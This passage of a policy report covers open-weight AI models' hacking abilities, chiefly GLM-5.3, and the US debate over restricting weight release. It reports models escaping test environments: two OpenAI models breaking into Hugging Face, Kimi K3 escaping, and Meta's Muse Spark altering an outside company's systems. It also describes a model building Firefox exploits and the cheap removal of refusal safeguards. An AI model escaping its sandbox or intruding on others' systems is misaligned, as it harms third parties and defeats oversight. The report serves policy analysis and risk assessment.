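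GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In separate tests, the company asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had used code memorized in training. A planted flaw is much easier to find by comparing the program with a memorized clean copy than by analyzing the program alone. Irregular has seen closed models use memorized code too, so high scores on such tests may exaggerate how well any of these models would find unknown flaws.

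Japan's AI Safety Institute almost underestimated GLM-5.3. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report, the model averaged 0.61 points out of 16 in the institute's first ExploitBench run, well below GLM-5.2. On 32 of the 41 tasks, it submitted no code for scoring. The testers then changed three settings that affect how the model reasons and whether it can see its earlier reasoning. GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34, while GLM-5.2 reached 3.37 with the same settings. GLM-5.3 ran code of its choice in seven tasks, and GLM-5.2 did so in none.

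Judged by the first run alone, the new model would have seemed nearly harmless. The institute warned that a low score does not prove a model lacks an ability, because users of open weights can keep changing the tools and settings. It also warned against reading too much into the high score. The test runs V8 without the other protections of a real browser, and the model may have learned about the particular flaws it was tested on during training.

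CAISI scored GLM-5.3 at about 9.8 out of 16, or 61%, on the same test, but it counted the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute allowed only one. The 61% doesn't show that GLM-5.3 is better than Mythos Preview, which CAISI scored at 57% in July, because CAISI described no best-of-three rule then. Comparisons within one set-up are safer, and both Z.ai and the Japanese institute found that GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2.

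### Attacking real browsers

The research organisation Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on current software that had its protections in place. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how the team used a weakness in the way Firefox receives updates. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, publishes fixes to the code before they reach users, so an attacker who can work out the flaw from the fix has a short time to exploit it.

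For all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, GLM-5.3 built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. No company hosting the model blocked the work.

Before achieving this low price, the team had already spent more than $100,000 on research and preparation. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which the team reported and Mozilla has since repaired. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after the team spent about another $100,000, although Ament and colleagues do not regard this as strong evidence that a better set-up or a stronger open-weight model would fail. Even so, the successful attacks are more worrying than a high score on V8 alone, because the model had to defeat the protections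 of a browser that some 200 million people use.

### Did GLM-5.3 arrive when the lag suggested?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). If open-weight models trailed Mythos Preview by 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model of similar hacking ability would appear between 7 August and 7 November. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, four months and three weeks after the announcement.

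AISI had not forecast this result, and it warned that its figure did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It had measured the lag behind models released up to February, before those jumps, and none of the GLM-5.3 results above come from the tasks AISI used. The two models also seem closest in building exploits. On long attacks, Irregular had seen closed models begin a similar rise with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3.

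Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how much the lag can depend on the skill. Moonshot released the model on 16 July, with the weights due by 27 July, and the British and American institutes tested it together. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models.

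Kimi K3 lagged further in building exploits. It failed to run code of its choice in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the leading closed models succeeded in 20 on average. This was still consistent with a lag of 4 to 7 months, since Mythos Preview was only three months old. But anyone judging by Kimi K3 would probably have expected an open-weight model that was good at building exploits to take longer than the six weeks until GLM-5.3.

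### What defenders gained

The lag gives defenders time to prepare, provided they can use the closed model while it is ahead. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with it, according to Fasano and colleagues. They had almost five months before the GLM-5.3 weights came out. Defenders must also fix the flaws they find, and Epoch AI's experiment suggests that publishing a fix can help attackers until users install it. Epoch AI therefore recommends keeping fixes private until they are ready and releasing them faster.

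Many defenders never had access to Mythos Preview. Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source maintainers should also have advanced tools, and it offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. The company said it had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). SC Media described 1,097 of them as medium to high severity, whereas Axios described more than 1,000 as high or critical. These are the company's own counts, and the reported flaws have not necessarily been confirmed or fixed.

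Safeguards on closed models can also hinder defenders. Axios reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models after leading US models declined to help. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines does not need the developer's approval to analyse an attack.

Running GLM-5.3 privately requires expensive hardware. The model has about 753 billion weights, which take up roughly 1,500 gigabytes uncompressed. KIberblick calculated that a desktop computer costing a little over €10,000 could barely hold a compressed version of 467 gigabytes. It concluded that the release lowered the barrier for attackers less than the headlines suggested, since anyone with such a computer could already afford a subscription to a closed model.

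That argument compares the two options on cost, but a subscription comes with filters and an account that the developer can close. An attacker can also rent computing power or pay another company to run the model. The Japanese institute put the cost of running GLM-5.3 on all 41 ExploitBench tasks at $679, about $17 per task. Defenders searching their own code would also benefit from these low prices.

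### Evidence from real attacks

In August 2026, researchers at the company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. An agent is software that lets a model take actions on a computer. Open-source agents can run on closed models, so the attackers may not have used open weights. Japan's AI Safety Institute cited another reported case, in which attackers installed an open-weight model on hijacked cloud machines.

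These accounts are thin evidence of marginal risk, because neither shows how much a model contributed or whether the attackers could have done as well without it. Attacks are easier to document when the attackers use a closed model. Saxe points to two investigations, one into a spying campaign, that Anthropic could carry out because it monitors its own service. Nobody monitors private copies of open models this way, so a small number of reported cases would be weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

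## Whether the US government should restrict release, 2024 to 2026

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study what the government should do about powerful AI models with public weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) carried out the study. It asked for public comments, received 332, and published its findings in July 2024 as the *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*.

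NTIA recommended that the government leave the release of weights unrestricted for now, while watching for danger and preparing to step in. It also considered two alternatives, restricting release and accepting or promoting openness.

NTIA found that open weights let organisations with little money take part in AI research, reduce a few large developers' control of the market, and let people use a model without sending their data to anyone. The possible harms ranged from threats to national security to violations of privacy and civil rights. NTIA assessed how much risk open weights add beyond that of closed models and existing technology. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in future. A ban would also have hampered the research needed to decide whether restrictions were justified.

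NTIA acknowledged a weakness in this advice. Evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after somebody had built or released a dangerous model, when it could be too late to remove its dangerous abilities from circulation.

### Three steps and no public threshold

In the chapter *Recommendations*, NTIA divided the government's task into three steps.

1. Collect evidence. The government should test models, including closed ones, whose abilities show what open models may soon be able to do. For each risk it should choose warning signs, a threshold for each sign, and possible responses.
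2. Evaluate the evidence. Officials should compare the signs with the thresholds and track the capability lag, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway".
3. Act if the added risks substantially outweigh the added benefits. The government could forbid publication of the weights and allow only hosted access, or it could act elsewhere, for instance by controlling the physical materials for a weapon.

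NTIA admitted that the government did not have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

The government has since made the most progress on the first step. CAISI, the successor to the institute that NTIA expected to do the testing, has published assessments of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Meanwhile, the lag that gives the government time to prepare has shortened. Commenters told NTIA in 2024 that it was between 6 and 18 months, while AISI's July 2026 estimate for hacking was 4 to 7 months.

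The second step is incomplete because the government has published no threshold that would trigger action on open weights, though companies have thresholds for their own models, such as OpenAI's "High". NTIA had warned that a simple size threshold would become outdated, because Meta's Llama 3 8B already beat Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks. In June 2026 the think tank CNAS (2026) argued for judging Chinese models by absolute risk, regardless of how far they are from American ones. According to 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese summary of the CNAS report, CNAS wanted the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major release. That would speed up the evaluation, but officials would still have to decide which results called for action.

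The government has not taken the third step against releasing weights. The Trump administration initially encouraged release. When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Washington had been debating a ban a year earlier, and that America now needed to offer and export the best open models (Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

### The letter and the reply, July 2026

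A year later many of the strongest open-weight models were Chinese, and US companies were adopting them to save money. In early July CNBC reported that officials wanted to restrict this use, according to the Engadget article *The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI* (Cooper, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that the government could sanction Chinese developers who had stolen American technology through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

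Twenty-five companies and organisations replied on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Nvidia published. The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Microsoft's copy of the letter lists more than 250 names, including later signatories such as OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic is not on either list.

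The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without training a model or paying frontier prices for every task. They say the resulting competition lowers costs, and customers avoid depending on one supplier. They also argue that open weights give defenders tools comparable to attackers' and let outsiders find faults that a closed developer might miss. The signatories accept that open weights carry real risks, but they want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". They ask the government to provide more computing power for researchers and start-ups and to avoid premature restrictions. They say unlawful distillation should be addressed through targeted legal remedies.

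Dario Amodei, replying for Anthropic on 27 July, also rejected a ban. He called open models a public good if they lack dangerous abilities. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He said it also would not prevent what he feared most, an authoritarian government using AI for military dominance or repression, because that government could keep its best model secret.

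He proposed three other measures: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, cracking down on large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what should happen before release. Restricting a product only after demonstrated harm makes sense if the company can recall it, but a company cannot recall released weights. Compulsory testing, however, is closer to a ban than Amodei's wording suggests. He did not specify what would happen to an open model that failed. MacCarthy (2026) addresses this in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, arguing that reviews have force only if the government can forbid the models that fail them.

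Both sides also have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) describes the familiar strategy of making one product cheap to raise demand for another that goes with it. Other signatories publish open models, host them, or use them to cut costs. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain from weaker Chinese competitors. The chip controls it favours cost Nvidia sales. But OpenAI and Google signed the letter even though they earn money from closed models, so commercial interest does not fully predict a company's position.

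### Does wide access help defenders more than attackers?

The signatories' main example is computer security, where defenders need strong models to find flaws and rehearse attacks. Amodei thinks wide access is at least as likely to favour attackers, and his example is biology. A capable model might help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon. Defence could take years, even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines.

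These examples are compatible because some defenses take longer to deploy than others. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines in days, although GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox show how much can go wrong before users install it. A vaccine must be developed, tested and manufactured before millions of people can receive it. Defenders face those delays even with a better model, so equal access to models does not protect people equally against cyberattacks and disease.

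It is less clear how close today's models are to enabling such an attack. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) notes that four leading developers reported in mid-2025 that their models often exceeded human experts in biology, knowledge that could also help laboratories develop treatments. But the laboratory trial of models from that period found that they gave novices at most a modest advantage. MacCarthy describes a researcher who asked an open-weight model that does not refuse requests how to make poliovirus and got an answer, which shows that safeguards were missing but does not establish that the answer would work.

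The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October 2026. The case suggests that criminals use such tools, but does not show how much the model helped the attacker.

Amodei wants models tested before release to determine whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. Tests could reveal whether a model has a dangerous ability, but they do not measure how quickly hospitals, software firms and governments can respond, which also affects who benefits more.

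### Are a few closed providers a danger in themselves?

The signatories warn that a few closed models would become single points of failure. Amodei grants that open weights strengthen competition "at least for some use cases" but does not answer this warning directly.

An event six weeks before the letter supports this argument. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A company running downloaded weights on its own machines would not have lost access.

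Closed models can also cause harm directly. Two OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, carrying out 17,600 hacking actions on the internet in five days, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026). This supports the claim that closed models are not safe by default, but it is little evidence that open ones are safer. MacCarthy reports that the open-weight Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, but did not break into anyone else's systems.

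The competition argument has stronger evidence. In October the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Chinese models there were priced as low as a seventeenth of comparable American ones, according to 虎嗅网's summary of the CNAS report. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports from the House investigation that Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen in an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. It also reports that Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from Moonshot AI so it could offer a rival product without training a model from scratch.

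These figures do not measure how much competition the leading closed developers face. OpenRouter counts only the traffic that passes through it, and Airbnb told Reuters that its AI work runs overwhelmingly on American models. Customers who need models with the strongest hacking or research abilities still have few suppliers. Open weights reduce dependence on a supplier but do not end it. DoorDash told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that it might need up to six months to replace one that is built into a larger system.

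The low prices may not last. The House Homeland Security Committee says that Chinese developers are making heavy losses with state support, and that new licences require some large users to negotiate separate terms. Customers can keep the versions they have downloaded, but might have to pay for newer ones. The opposite worry is that free models could remove the reward for investing in the frontier. Truth on the Market replies that customers will keep paying for frontier abilities if these are worth the price, and that switching to free models would be ordinary competition.

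### What officials did

In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary review of advanced models. Officials described the scheme to companies on 4 August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), developers can submit a closed model for up to 30 days of government review before release if it is state of the art and poses a national security risk. The scheme does not cover open-weight models, and sources said officials had not clearly defined "state of the art" or "national security risk".

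Mitchell reported that officials told companies the review might later include open models. But a voluntary review gives the government little influence over foreign developers. One lobbyist told Axios that the review was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

That reason does not apply to American developers. MacCarthy points out that Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached and altered an outside company's systems during testing, and that Meta planned to release the weights of version 1.2. Under the August scheme, the decision to publish the weights would exclude version 1.2 from the review. Fortune (2026) reported that the exclusion could also benefit companies trying to catch up with the leaders. The details were still secret in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the scheme covered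 among the unknowns.

In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). By mid-October the administration had not sanctioned any Chinese developer over distillation. Zhou (2026) wrote in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that technical defences and limits on government purchasing were taking the place of a general ban. In November AsiaOne carried a Reuters report that officials were considering whether to require companies to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use.

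On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation. The chairmen, both Republicans, compared Chinese models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE network equipment that Congress later paid $5 billion to replace. According to the Select Committee's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the investigation examined misuse, where the models came from, possible distillation, and whether American companies had an affordable alternative.

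The 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme, a standard for tracing a model's origin, and systematic testing of Chinese models. Bot Mutiny reports that the committees want to bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* adds that the chairmen asked for American open-weight developers to get access to federal computers.

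These measures concern who uses Chinese models. They could reduce dependence on those models and protect sensitive systems, but they would not stop criminals from getting the weights. The committees report that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards cost an estimated $4,400 and cut its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. Industry still saw a threat to access, and on 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve it, according to *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026).

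### What a restriction could reach

The US government has the most power over an American developer before the developer publishes a model's weights. Congress could require a licence for release, or officials could try to use existing export law. After publication, the government can act only against the services that distribute or run the weights. MacCarthy argues that this power is still useful, because the government could order Hugging Face to remove a model and Amazon, Google and Microsoft to stop running it. He says laws against guns and child abuse images are useful even though some criminals evade them.

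His argument is strongest for the largest models, since an attacker who can't afford the hardware for GLM-5.3 has to rent it. It is weaker for models that run on a desktop computer, and for attackers who use hijacked or foreign machines. An article in the online journal Just Security also warns that restricting only American developers would direct the rest of the world towards Chinese models without slowing China's progress.

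US export controls have so far not covered open weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration created a licensing category for the weights of advanced closed models but excluded published ones. The Commerce Department is not enforcing even that rule, according to Tech Policy Press. The department's June order to Anthropic worked because Anthropic could switch off a service. Z.ai was already on the department's Entity List when it published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The listing restricts what Americans can sell to Z.ai but does not stop them from downloading the company's weights.

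A ban on publishing weights could also conflict with the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a dispute over export rules for encryption, a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code. That protection may not extend to weights, because people write code partly for other people to read, whereas weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read in that way. The government can also restrict even protected speech if its security interest is strong enough. NTIA left these questions open and advised officials to consult constitutional lawyers before acting.

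### Between a ban and free release

Tiered release would match access to a model's risk. A developer could publish a harmless model at once, offer a riskier one first to vetted researchers and defenders, and provide the most dangerous only through a hosted service. Another article in Just Security favours choosing how to release a model by its risk over export controls. NTIA listed similar forms of structured access among the government's options, and Z.ai did something similar voluntarily when it limited GLM-5.3 to partners for two weeks. But a compulsory scheme would need the thresholds that the government has not published.

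A safe harbour would protect a developer from some lawsuits over misuse if it had met set conditions before release, such as testing the model after hostile fine-tuning and publishing the results. This would reward the kind of work OpenAI did on gpt-oss without forbidding anything. It would have little effect on developers with no reason to fear American courts, and if the conditions were lax, it could protect a company that had released a dangerous model.

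The European Union's AI Act (2024) already uses a form of tiering. It exempts developers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, provided the weights are public. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", a category the law presumes to include any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of those models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if the weights are public. The law applies to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU.

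China promotes open release. The House Homeland Security Committee quotes a State Council directive to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". In October the commerce ministry said it firmly opposed US sanctions on Chinese AI companies (李, 2026). Amodei and MacCarthy accept that their proposals would need Beijing's cooperation, and Amodei thinks a limited agreement on biological weapons is possible because it would also serve China's interests. The House committee also mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Since most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, such restrictions could slow their spread more than any measure US officials have proposed.
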